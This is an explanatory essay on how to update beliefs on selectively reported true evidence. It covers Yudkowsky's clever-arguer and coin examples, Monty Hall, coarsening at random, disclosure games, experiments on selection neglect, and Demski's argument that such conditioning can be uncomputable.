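# Filtered evidence: how to update on what a clever arguer chose to show

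## What a selected true statement tells you

Filtered evidence is true information that someone chose to show because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. For example, a film poster quotes the only two kind reviews out of twenty, or a defense lawyer calls the witnesses who help the client. Neither needs to lie, but the listener still has a problem because someone selected which true statements to present. *Filtered Evidence*, a wiki entry on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, warns that such evidence can mislead badly, but adds that it can still be useful to a careful listener.

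According to probability theory, a listener should update both on what the speaker reported and on the fact that the speaker chose to report it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gave this rule the form that later discussion on the forum starts from, including Abram Demski's 2020 argument that a reasoner whose beliefs a program can calculate cannot always follow it. The rule needs only a little arithmetic.

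### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. Odds of 3:1 in favor of rain amount to a probability of 3/4, and in general odds of a:b amount to a/(a + b). The likelihood ratio of an observation is the number of times more probable that observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's mind on evidence, then takes one line:

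new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a blue stamp appears on 60% of boxes that hold a diamond and on 30% of empty ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a buyer who starts at even odds moves to 2:1 in favor of a diamond after seeing the stamp, a probability of 2/3. A likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying ratios, so three separate one-bit observations multiply the odds by eight. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on an online mathematics encyclopedia, recommends counting in bits partly because a bit changes the odds by the same factor whatever odds the listener starts with.

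### The clever arguer and the two boxes

The blue stamp comes from a story that Yudkowsky told shortly before the 2007 post. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Several signs give inconclusive evidence about which one. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds, and shiny boxes are perhaps less likely to hold one. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner bids more, and box B's owner wins. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favors B, leaves out every sign that favors A, and reads the sheet to a buyer. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false, and the buyer cannot look at the boxes.

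Naive conditioning means updating on the reported facts alone, as if the speaker's choice to report them carried no information. Yudkowsky objects that an arguer with enough different signs to pick from could then make the buyer believe anything. The stamp is real, and boxes with stamps do hold diamonds more often, so a naive buyer multiplies the odds by the stamp's ratio, then by the ratio for each other sign on the sheet. If A's owner had bid more, the arguer would have picked signs favoring A, and the same buyer facing the same boxes would have ended up confident in A.

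There is also a formal way to see the mistake. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky gives that name to a simple consequence of the probability axioms: the average of the probabilities a person might hold after looking at some evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the probability they hold now. In symbols,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

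The buyer knows before the arguer speaks that every item on the sheet will favor B. If every possible speech would raise the buyer's confidence in B, the buyer's average confidence afterwards would be higher than the starting probability, but the two must be equal. A buyer who expected such a rise would have to raise the probability of B before the speech.

The opposite answer is to ignore the arguer altogether. It starts from the correct observation that what the arguer wrote at the bottom of the sheet depended on the bids. Unless the owners know something about the contents and bid accordingly, the bare claim that B holds the diamond is evidence only about the owners' budgets.

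The signs an arguer lists in support of the claim are informative, because they had to come from the boxes. An arguer hired to argue for an empty box will usually find fewer and weaker signs. For example, two prosecutors may both be paid to secure a conviction, but one produces ten eyewitnesses and camera footage, while the other can offer only that the defendant once got into a fight at school. A juror who dismisses both speeches as advocacy ignores most of the information the trial offered. A clever arguer's case is therefore evidence whenever a case that good is easier to make for a true conclusion than for a false one. The evidence may be weak, but it is worthless only if equally persuasive cases are just as easy to make for false conclusions, and then the listener's standards of persuasion are as much a problem as the arguer.

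Selective reporting is what a reader has to correct for, not the arguer's motive. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr oops*, one participant points out that an experimenter who badly wants a result does no harm to a reader who updates by Bayes' rule, as long as the experimenter reports all the data. The harm comes from reporting only a favorable part of the data to a reader who thinks it is complete.

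So the buyer should neither take the signs at face value nor ignore them. To judge how much weight they deserve, the buyer needs to know the arguer's reporting rule, the procedure a speaker uses to decide what to report in each possible situation.

### Ten flips of a coin

Yudkowsky works this out numerically for a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, with both cases equally likely at the outset. Each head is one bit of evidence that the coin favors heads, because heads is twice as likely if it does, and each tail is one bit of evidence that it favors tails. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How probable is it now that the coin favors heads?

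The answer depends on how the speaker came to mention those three flips:

| Reporting rule | What the listener learns about the other flips | Odds that the coin favors heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 4, 6 and 9, chosen in advance, whatever they show | Nothing | 8:1 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| All the heads and only the heads | All seven were tails | 1:16 | 1/17 ≈ 0.06 |
| Three heads picked at random from those available | Only that there were at least three heads in all | 1.42:1 | 0.59 |
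| The first three heads | Flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails | 1:8 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The last three heads | Flips 5, 7, 8 and 10 were tails | 1:2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

If the speaker chose the three positions in advance, the listener can update as if they had seen those flips themselves. Each head doubles the odds, so three heads give 8:1. Naive conditioning gives 8:1 under every rule in the table, but that is correct only under this one.

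If the speaker reports every head, any unmentioned flip must have been a tail. Each of the three heads doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each of the seven tails halves them, so the odds are multiplied by 8/128, or 1/16. The listener should be fairly sure that the coin favors tails, even though the speaker mentioned only evidence that it favors heads.

The speaker who reports the first three heads reveals a little less. Flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 must have been tails, because they came before the third head and the speaker didn't mention them, but flip 10 could be heads or tails. Three doublings and six halvings leave odds of 1:8.

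The case of three heads picked at random is less obvious. The numbers 4, 6 and 9 are uninformative because the speaker was just as likely to draw any other three positions, so you learn only that the ten flips contained at least three heads. This happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favors heads and 70.1% of the time with a coin that favors tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99.7/70.1, or about 1.42, which is half a bit of evidence rather than the three bits it seemed to be.

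Selection can also make a statement stronger evidence than it sounds. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, a speaker decides in advance to give the results of flips 4, 6 and 9 only if the probability that the coin favors heads exceeds 98%. If that means the speaker's own probability after seeing all ten flips, the speaker must have seen at least eight heads, since seven give odds of only 16:1. At least five of the seven unreported flips were therefore heads, which brings the listener's odds to about 101:1, or a probability of 0.99. The same true statement can thus support a probability anywhere from 0.06 to 0.99, depending on how the speaker chose what to report.

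In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis (2019) works out the odds for a speaker who reports flips at positions chosen in advance and for one who reports all the heads. Davis observes that selection never misleads a listener who knows the rule, though a listener who is wrong about the rule can be badly misled. A listener who knows the rule can therefore learn even from a hired arguer. Suppose the arguer is hired to make the coin look heads-favoring and reports every head. Five heads out of ten leave the odds even, seven put them at 16:1 in favor of a heads-favoring coin, and three are evidence against one.

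In each of these calculations, the listener conditions on the report. Yudkowsky explains this in terms of possible worlds. On hearing that the fourth flip was heads, the listener should keep only the worlds in which a speaker with this reporting rule would have said so, rather than all the worlds in which the fourth flip was heads.

### The host who opens a door

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. One of three rooms contains $100,000 and the other two are empty. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 2, revealing an empty room, and offers a switch to door 3. Most people conclude that the two remaining doors are equally likely to lead to the money. This is naive conditioning, because it uses the fact that room 2 is empty but ignores how the host chose which door to open. Yudkowsky works through three rules the host might follow.

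Under the usual Monty Hall rule, the host always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that has an empty room behind it. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2. If the money is behind door 3, he had to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and if he decides by a fair coin toss, he opens door 2 half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3 as if it is behind door 1, so the odds are 2:1 for door 3 and the contestant should switch. The exact odds depend on how the host decides when he has a choice. If he always opens door 2 in that case, the odds are even. If he opens door 2 only when he has to, then opening it shows that the money is behind door 3. Switching is at least as good as staying under all of these variants.

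Suppose instead that the host always opens door 2, wherever the money is. When he opens it, you learn only that the money isn't there. Doors 1 and 3 then have a probability of 1/2 each, so the popular answer is correct for this host.

A third kind of host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the door with the money. If he opens one, the money is behind door 1, and the contestant should stay with it.

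### When face value is safe

Naive conditioning gave the right answer for the flips chosen in advance and for the host who always opens door 2. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern set out exactly when it does. They compare two ways of describing a situation. One lists only the possible states of the world, such as the three places the money could be. The other lists every combination of a state and a report the speaker might make in it, with the probability of each. Conditioning in the larger description is always correct, so naive conditioning, which uses the smaller one, is correct when it gives the same result.

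The condition goes by the name "coarsening at random" in statistics. Take a report that is always true when made, and let U be the set of worlds it leaves open. Naive conditioning on U is correct if and only if

P(report | w) = P(report | w′) for all worlds w and w′ in U that had any probability to begin with.

A report must be equally probable in every world it leaves open if the odds among those worlds are to stay the same. Every likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so applying Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds.

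The usual Monty Hall host cannot meet this condition for both of the doors he might open:

- If the money is behind door 3 he must open door 2, so the condition requires him to open door 2 for certain when the money is behind door 1.
- If the money is behind door 2 he must open door 3, so the condition requires him to open door 3 for certain when the money is behind door 1.

The host cannot do both, so no way of choosing between the doors, fair or otherwise, makes it correct for the contestant to update only on the room being empty. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that when a speaker has two possible reports and sometimes makes each, the condition fails for at least one of them unless the worlds compatible with both have a total probability of 0 or 1.

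They apply it in detail to an older puzzle in which the failure is easier to see. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Naive conditioning lowers a's chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whether the jailer names b or c. Prisoner a could therefore apparently have lowered the estimate without asking, which conservation of expected evidence rules out.

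The condition is certain to hold only when no two possible reports are compatible with the same world. The speaker who always gives flips 4, 6 and 9 meets this requirement, because there are eight possible reports, from three heads to three tails, and any sequence of ten flips fits exactly one of them. With the speaker who picks three heads at random, several reports can fit the same sequence. If the only heads were flips 4, 6 and 9, the speaker was certain to report them. If all ten flips were heads, the speaker had 120 triples to choose from, so this report had a chance of 1 in 120. The report therefore favors worlds with few heads, which lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.59.

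Statisticians care about the condition because data can go missing even when nobody is hiding them. In a drug trial, some patients drop out before the final measurement. The analyst can estimate the drug's effect from the remaining patients if it worked just as well for those who left, but if people left because the drug wasn't working, the remaining patients are filtered evidence. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of reports is consistent with coarsening at random when the number of possible reports is finite. So a listener who has only the reports cannot show that the condition fails, however many reports there are. To judge whether it holds, the listener has to know how the reports arose.

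The larger description has its own difficulties. The listener often does not know the probabilities, such as how often the jailer would name b when he could name either. Worse, the listener may not know what the possible reports were. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate this with the Judy Benjamin puzzle, in which a soldier is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory. Headquarters radios her that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in a particular part of it, and then the radio dies. To condition on that message properly, she would need a list of everything headquarters might have said instead and when it would have said each thing. Nobody has such a list, and she could hardly have guessed what form it should take until the message came. Even a listener who could write the list might find it too long to compute with.

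They mention ignoring the extra information as a fallback, which in many situations does better than naive conditioning, in a sense they describe as precise. For example, if the jailer chooses fairly when he could name either b or c, the probability that prisoner a will be executed is still 2/3 after a hears a name. He would have believed the same if he had covered his ears. But then he wouldn't have learned that b is going to die, so ignoring the report is still worse than interpreting it correctly.

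### Dismissing an argument because someone filtered it

Courts deal with filtering by hearing a second arguer. If one speaker reports every head and an opponent reports every tail, the listener has the whole sequence and need not work out how either speaker chose what to report. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer in the case of the boxes. He is less hopeful about questions with many sides, or with answers that neither party has reason to look for.

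He also warns against using the idea as an excuse. Almost every argument reaches its audience through somebody's selection, so a person who ignored filtered arguments could dismiss anything they did not want to hear. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually cares about the subject and has probably already met the best points on their own side. The opponent's silence about those points therefore gives them no reason to suppose that there are more favorable facts they have not seen. As he writes, "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence," and so is the uncomfortable fact that the opponent reported.

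In the coin example, how much a listener should discount the speaker's report depends on which flips she has already seen. Suppose two listeners both know that the speaker is selecting and reports all the heads. The first has seen none of the flips. When she hears that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads, she infers that the other seven were tails and moves from even odds to 1:16, four bits away from the speaker's conclusion. The second had already watched those seven come up tails, so he was at 1:128 before the report. He learns only about the three heads, counts them at full value, and moves three bits toward the speaker's conclusion, also arriving at 1:16. The first listener discounts the report entirely because of the tails she had not seen, which the second had already taken into account.

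That is why Yudkowsky reserves his suspicion for a person hearing a one-sided case for the first time. It is also why his argument offers only limited reassurance to partisans who want to weigh an opponent's facts fairly. He says only that they "probably" know their own side's strongest arguments, and a person who adopted a conclusion without learning the reasons for it is closer to the listener who has seen none of the coin flips.

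## When the speaker's rule is unknown or strategic

The listeners in the coin and door examples knew the speaker's reporting rule and heard one complete report. A buyer facing a clever arguer is usually worse off because the points come one at a time, the buyer cannot tell how many are left, and the arguer may be choosing them based on how they expect the buyer to react.

### When the arguer stops

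Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post disagreed about when the buyer should allow for the arguer's bias. One proposed that the buyer lower the probability that box B holds the diamond on first learning that someone will argue for B, then raise it with each point. The probability returns to 50% when the arguments are about as good as evenly balanced evidence would allow. Another reader replied with an example in which lightning kills the arguer just after he announces which box he favors. The buyer has learned almost nothing about the boxes and should still be at about 50%, so the announcement should not have lowered the probability.

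In Yudkowsky's account, the probability starts at 50% and rises with every point the arguer makes, including the first, because each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer. It drops sharply when the arguer says "therefore," because the buyer then learns that there are no more points.

Suppose four signs may appear on box B. Each appears independently, with probability 2/3 if the box holds the diamond and 1/3 if it doesn't. The arguer names every sign that is present, in random order, and then stops.

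| Signs named so far | Probability of a diamond, before the buyer knows if there are more | Probability if the arguer stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

After seeing two signs, the buyer knows the box has at least two. That happens 72 times in 81 if the diamond is there and 33 times in 81 if it isn't, so the odds are 72:33, which is a probability of 0.69. Naive conditioning would give 4:1, or 0.80. If the arguer then stops, the buyer knows that two signs are present and two are missing. These cancel, and the probability returns to 0.50.

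A later reader objected that a belief which rises with every point breaks conservation of expected evidence. It would if the next point were certain to come, but the arguer might stop instead. At each stage, the buyer's two possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one:

- At the start: 145/162 × 80/145 + 17/162 × 1/17 = 81/162 = 0.50
- After one sign: 105/145 × 72/105 + 40/145 × 8/40 = 80/145 ≈ 0.55
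- After two signs: 57/105 × 48/57 + 48/105 × 24/48 = 72/105 ≈ 0.69
- After three signs: 17/57 × 16/17 + 40/57 × 32/40 = 48/57 ≈ 0.84

In each line, the first product is for the case where the arguer names another sign, and the second is for the case where he stops. After one sign, for example, the buyer's estimate has a 72% chance of rising modestly to 0.69 and a 28% chance of falling steeply to 0.20.

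The arguer's silence is evidence against the box only if it shows that the arguer has run out of signs. If lightning interrupts the arguer after the second sign, the buyer's probability stays at 0.69. It also stays there if the arguer has time for only two points.

The discount can also come before the arguer finishes if some signs are stronger than others. Suppose box B could have a strong sign, found on 90% of boxes with diamonds and 10% of boxes without, and a weak one with the usual 2/3 and 1/3. An arguer who always presents the strongest sign first opens with the weak one. The buyer can infer that the strong sign is missing, so the probability that B contains a diamond falls at once from 0.50 to 0.18, even though the arguer's statement was true and favored B.

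### Being wrong about the rule

These figures hold only if the buyer is right that the arguer names every sign. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis is mainly concerned with listeners who are wrong about the speaker's rule. Suppose a speaker who mentions every head reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. A listener who thinks the speaker chose those positions in advance ends up at 0.89 instead of 0.06, without having heard anything false.

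A listener who is unsure of the rule can average over the possibilities. Suppose you think the speaker is equally likely to have picked three positions at random before looking or to be reporting all the heads. Averaged over the two rules, this exact report has a probability of 0.00130 if the coin favors heads and 0.00124 if it favors tails. The odds that the coin favors heads are then about 1.05:1, a probability of 0.51, so you have learned almost nothing about the coin. This answer is correct given your uncertainty, but it depends on considering the right rules and assigning them sensible probabilities.

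If the listener wrongly trusts the speaker to be impartial, and there are enough flips to choose from, the speaker can make the listener believe anything. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips yield about 100 tails, and the speaker can report only those. Suppose the listener starts with even odds between this coin and one that lands tails 99% of the time. Each reported tail multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong coin by 99, so three tails bring them to nearly a million to one.

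Listeners can detect one biased speaker fairly easily if other people report on the same coin. If Helga reports heads more readily than tails, her reports will differ from everyone else's, and listeners can allow for that. Comparing speakers doesn't help if they all leave out the same things. This can happen even when the speakers believe they are being honest, because they respond to the same pressures. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

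Davis models this with a society divided into Blues and Greens. A third of the facts sound favorable to the Blues, a third to the Greens and a third to neither. In a Green city, people who report more than one blue fact for every three green ones risk losing friends and promotions. Suppose nine facts bear on some decision, three of each kind. Green partisans report the green and neutral facts but not the blue ones. People who care about accuracy but fear punishment report the same six facts plus one blue fact each. They don't all pick the same blue fact, so all nine facts enter the discussion, but each blue fact comes up a third as often as the others.

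Davis scores the quality of the resulting decision by how evenly the discussion covers the nine facts, measured as entropy in bits. Perfectly even coverage scores 3.17, the cautious truth-seekers score 3.03, and the partisans score 2.58. Davis warns that the assumptions are made up, so the scores illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is in real life. The mechanism most misleads newcomers who believe that the community reports whatever it finds. They would conclude from the 3:1 ratio that the facts mostly favor the Greens.

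Davis suggests, as a partial remedy, that speakers announce their reporting rule, because a listener who knows the rule can correct for it. In the post's words, "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind." But speakers can do this only if announcing the rule doesn't bring the same punishment, and a speaker who wants to mislead has no reason to announce it.

### Why a skeptical listener can force disclosure

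Economists study such speakers in disclosure games, in which a sender has verifiable evidence and can withhold it from a receiver but cannot fake it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) found that the sender ends up disclosing everything, which is surprisingly good for the receiver. The argument is called unraveling.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. Every seller has an inspection report that proves the car's value, and can either show the report or keep quiet.

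1. If no seller shows a report, buyers pay the average value, 3. The owners of cars worth 4 and 5 can get more by showing theirs.
2. The silent sellers now have cars worth 1, 2 or 3, so buyers pay 2 for a car without a report. The owner of a car worth 3 does better to show the report.
3. The remaining silent sellers have cars worth 1 or 2, and buyers pay 1.5. The owner of a car worth 2 shows the report.
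4. Only the owners of the worst cars are left, so buyers pay 1 to anyone who stays silent.

The buyer learns the value of every car, including those whose owners said nothing. The sellers' motives don't matter, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever a seller leaves out.

This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a report. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, calls that assumption crucial and credits Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing what happens without it. Suppose half the sellers never had their cars inspected and cannot prove it. A silent seller may now have a bad report or none, so the unraveling stops partway. Buyers pay 2.57 when a seller shows no report. Sellers who have reports show them if their cars are worth 3 or more and withhold them if their cars are worth 1 or 2. Sellers who have no report get less than the 3 their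 cars are worth on average, because buyers suspect them of hiding a bad one. If only one seller in ten lacks a report, the price of a car shown without one falls to 1.71, and only the owners of the worst cars still withhold their reports.

A speaker who shows some evidence may still be hiding more. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. The manager then shows investors a trading record but can cut off its beginning. Investors don't know when trading began, so even a long record could be missing some bad early weeks.

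A speaker with a lot of data can also make the selection look natural. In Gao's model, the speaker drops observations until the rest resemble what a better state of the world would have produced. Suppose a coin that lands heads a third of the time is flipped 1,000 times, giving about 333 heads and 667 tails. A speaker who drops 500 of the tails is left with 500 flips, about two-thirds of them heads, which is what a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time would produce. A listener who knows there were 1,000 flips isn't fooled, but one who doesn't know has to treat everyone with 500 such flips with some suspicion, including speakers who are showing all they have. Gao finds that speakers with a lot of data and a bad case gain from this, while those with a good case or little data lose.

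### Committing to silence

Unraveling hurts the speaker, who may want to prevent it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that reduces the problem to two cases. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best strategy. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low.

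If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Never showing is cheaper because the loss is squared, so a single answer of 1 costs her more than two answers of 1/2. If she lost p dollars instead of p², where p is Bob's answer, the two policies would cost the same.

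So before the draw, Alice would like to commit visibly to never showing the card. Once she holds a low card, though, showing it saves her 25 cents, and if Bob expects her to show a low card, he will take her silence to mean a high one. Demski and Garrabrant use the game to motivate updateless decision theory, which recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to. If Alice follows it, and Bob understands her well enough to predict this, he learns nothing from her silence, because she would have been silent with either card.

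A speaker may also want to commit to openness but be unable to. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public experiment, may then run others in private, and discloses only the results it likes. In one example, a drug company must register some trials but can run more after approval. Suppose that after the public trial, doctors think the drug is as likely to work as not, and they prescribe it to some patients. The company could then run a decisive private trial and publish it only if the drug works. Doctors who hear nothing more should therefore suspect a failed trial, even if the company never ran one.

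Dai and colleagues use the term "naive belief" for what a listener would conclude from the disclosed evidence if the sender had hidden nothing, which is what naive conditioning gives. If doctors know that the company can run at most two more trials, the company can lead them to the naive belief by running two uninformative trials and publishing both, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If doctors don't know how many trials the company could run, publishing two doesn't prove this. When they are uncertain enough, and the company would gain by publishing selectively after the public trial, the company does worse in every equilibrium than if it could commit to hiding nothing.

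### How people treat missing evidence

The receivers in these models infer everything they can from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a simple sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders held back.

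That might be because receivers misjudged the senders' strategy. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) ruled this out by using a computer as the speaker and telling participants its rule. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side as the guess, adding others only if needed to make three. A participant who had guessed "above" could work out that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average. In the control group, the screen showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number, so both groups had the same information.

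In one round, participants first saw 150, and those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. The right estimate was 110, while the four visible numbers averaged 130. The median answer was 110 among the 38 people in the control group and 120 among the 74 who had to infer the missing numbers.

Although the overall answer was middling, about 60% of participants across this version and two variants could best be described as either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them altogether. Reminding participants to think about the numbers they could not see cut the neglect roughly in half, which suggests that many people had not thought of the missing evidence. People who had already done six rounds and learned the true answers did no better, so experience helped less than the results of Jin and colleagues might suggest.

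López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied what the listener knows about the rule, using a setup close to Yudkowsky's coin. Each participant had an urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of only 10%. On average, about half the visible balls are then red even if the urn is only 10% red. Each of three groups had 62 students:

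| What the students knew | How often they guessed "60% red" |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| Only that the computer hid some draws | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The right frequency is about one in three. Students who knew the rule came close to it, while students given only a vague warning did hardly better than those given none. They were also just as confident, and their confidence grew over the ten rounds even as the proportion of red among the visible balls became far too high for any of the three urns.

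This supports Davis's advice to announce the rule itself, since a general admission of selectivity made little difference. But Enke's participants also knew the rule, and many still ignored the missing numbers. Task difficulty may explain why the results differ. Enke found more neglect when the arithmetic was harder, even when working out a missing number was just as easy, and López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that their result depends on the problem being simple.

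### Two opposed arguers

In court, the other side has a reason to supply the missing evidence, so the jury isn't left to imagine it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the belief that such competition brings out everything relevant. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the question and the parties' interests, because skepticism can then bring out the relevant information even from a single speaker. If the decision maker lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough.

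It does work if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, a condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica take from Milgrom and Roberts. A lawsuit over damages meets this condition, because the defendant wants to prove the true figure if the judge is about to award too much, and the plaintiff does if the judge is about to award too little. A dispute between two companies over which of them invented a device may not meet it, because if a third company invented it first, neither litigant wants the judge to find out. Even when the condition holds, the party who wants the truth known must also have the evidence for it.

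Two opposed arguers can also mislead an audience that takes what it sees at face value, even if they get equal time. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider two advocates, each with their own studies, and an audience that averages whatever results it sees. Suppose each advocate has 100 studies, of which 20 give a result of 9 and 80 give a result of 4. The true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows only 4s. If the audience sees equally many of each, it estimates 6.5.

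The remedy in their model is to give the advocates equal opportunity instead. Each study gets its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds the study. The first advocate then fills 20 slots with 9s and the second fills 80 with 4s, so the audience's average is 5. This fails if advocates can transfer unused time to their favorite studies, because 20 studies then get as much attention as 80 and the audience's average returns to 6.5. The equal split also requires both sides to draw on the same kind of evidence. Otherwise, the division of time that leads the audience to the right answer may depend on what that answer is.

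## Demski's argument that some beliefs about an honest speaker cannot be computed

Earlier listeners had trouble because they did not know the speaker's reporting rule, or because the speaker chose what to show with their reaction in mind. Demski (2020) argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that a listener with neither problem may still be unable to condition on the report, because no program can calculate all the resulting beliefs. This can happen even when the speaker never says anything false and follows a rule so simple that the listener can predict the next statement.

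### Listing theorems and recognizing them

A yes-or-no question is computable if some program answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. For example, a program can tell whether any number is prime by trying every smaller divisor. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list it, so that every member eventually appears and nothing else does. The program may run forever and list the members in any order, so if an item hasn't appeared after a year, you can't tell whether it is still to come or isn't in the set.

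The theorems of Peano arithmetic form such a set. Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A program can check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof, so it can go through all strings, shortest first, and print the conclusion of each valid proof. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some sentences are neither theorems nor refutable.

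No program can reliably tell theorems from refutable sentences, even if it may answer as it likes about the undecided ones. Logicians call the two sets recursively inseparable. To see why, suppose there were a program, Sorter, that always answers, with "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. Someone could then write a second program, D. Given the text of any program M, D forms the sentence "M, run on its own text, answers no" and gives whatever answer Sorter gives to that sentence. Now run D on its own text:

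- If D answers "no," the sentence is true, and the record of the run supplies a proof of it. The sentence is therefore a theorem, so Sorter answers "yes," and so does D.
- If D answers "yes," the record of the run disproves the sentence. Sorter therefore answers "no," and so does D.

Both cases are contradictory, so Sorter cannot exist.

### The four conditions

Demski claims that a listener who updates by Bayes' rule on a series of statements cannot meet four conditions at once:

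1. **A rich hypothesis space.** For any computably enumerable set of statements, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
2. **Belief that the speaker is honest.** The listener distinguishes a sentence X from the event that the speaker claims X at time t, and P(X | speaker claims X at t) = 1 whenever that claim has a probability above 0.
3. **Minimally consistent beliefs.** Every sentence X has a negation X\*, and P(X) + P(X\*) ≤ 1.
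4. **Computable beliefs.** Some program can calculate the listener's probabilities to any required accuracy in finite time.

The first condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the speaker may be slow. The listener can imagine a speaker who repeats "1 = 1" for a very long time while a computation finishes, and then announces a difficult theorem. It is easy to predict what such a speaker will say next. Demski keeps the third condition weak, asking only that the listener avoid flat contradictions. A listener who saw every logical consequence of the axioms would already have uncomputable beliefs, which would make the result trivial.

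He labels the claim "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and offers a proof sketch.

### The proof

1. The theorems of Peano arithmetic are computably enumerable, so the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will state all of them and nothing else.
2. Some finite series of reports raises that probability above one half, say to 0.6.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the speaker will state every theorem at some point. The listener must therefore give a probability of at least 0.6 to eventually hearing any particular theorem, even one that the speaker won't reach for a million years.
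4. The listener is certain that whatever the speaker states is true, so every theorem has a probability of at least 0.6 now.
5. If X is refutable, its negation is a theorem and has a probability of at least 0.6. By minimal consistency, X has a probability of at most 0.4.
6. If the listener's beliefs were computable, a program could calculate the probability of any sentence to within 0.05 and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, so it would be the impossible Sorter.

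An undecided sentence might have a probability of exactly 0.5, but the argument still holds because the program still stops and either answer is acceptable. The argument also doesn't require anyone to know which reports raise the probability to 0.6. If the beliefs were computable, a program with those reports built in would exist, even if no one could find it, and its existence would be a contradiction.

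### Does the listener's confidence have to pass one half?

Demski's only reason for the second step is that the hypothesis makes distinct predictions. That is enough if the listener takes seriously one particular program that states the theorems in a fixed order. Suppose this program starts at a probability of 0.001. Half of the remaining 0.999 goes to a rival that differs from the program at the first statement, a quarter to one that first differs at the second, and so on. After ten statements that fit the program, the surviving rivals have a combined prior of 0.00098, and the program's probability has risen to 0.506. After twenty, it is 0.999.

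A simplicity prior would supply such a program, because it gives every program a positive initial probability, with less for longer ones, and at least one program lists the theorems. But using this prior adds an assumption, since the first condition requires only that the speaker might state all the theorems in some order. Every particular order could still have probability zero. For example, if the speaker tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to give a new theorem or repeat an old one, every infinite sequence of statements has probability zero.

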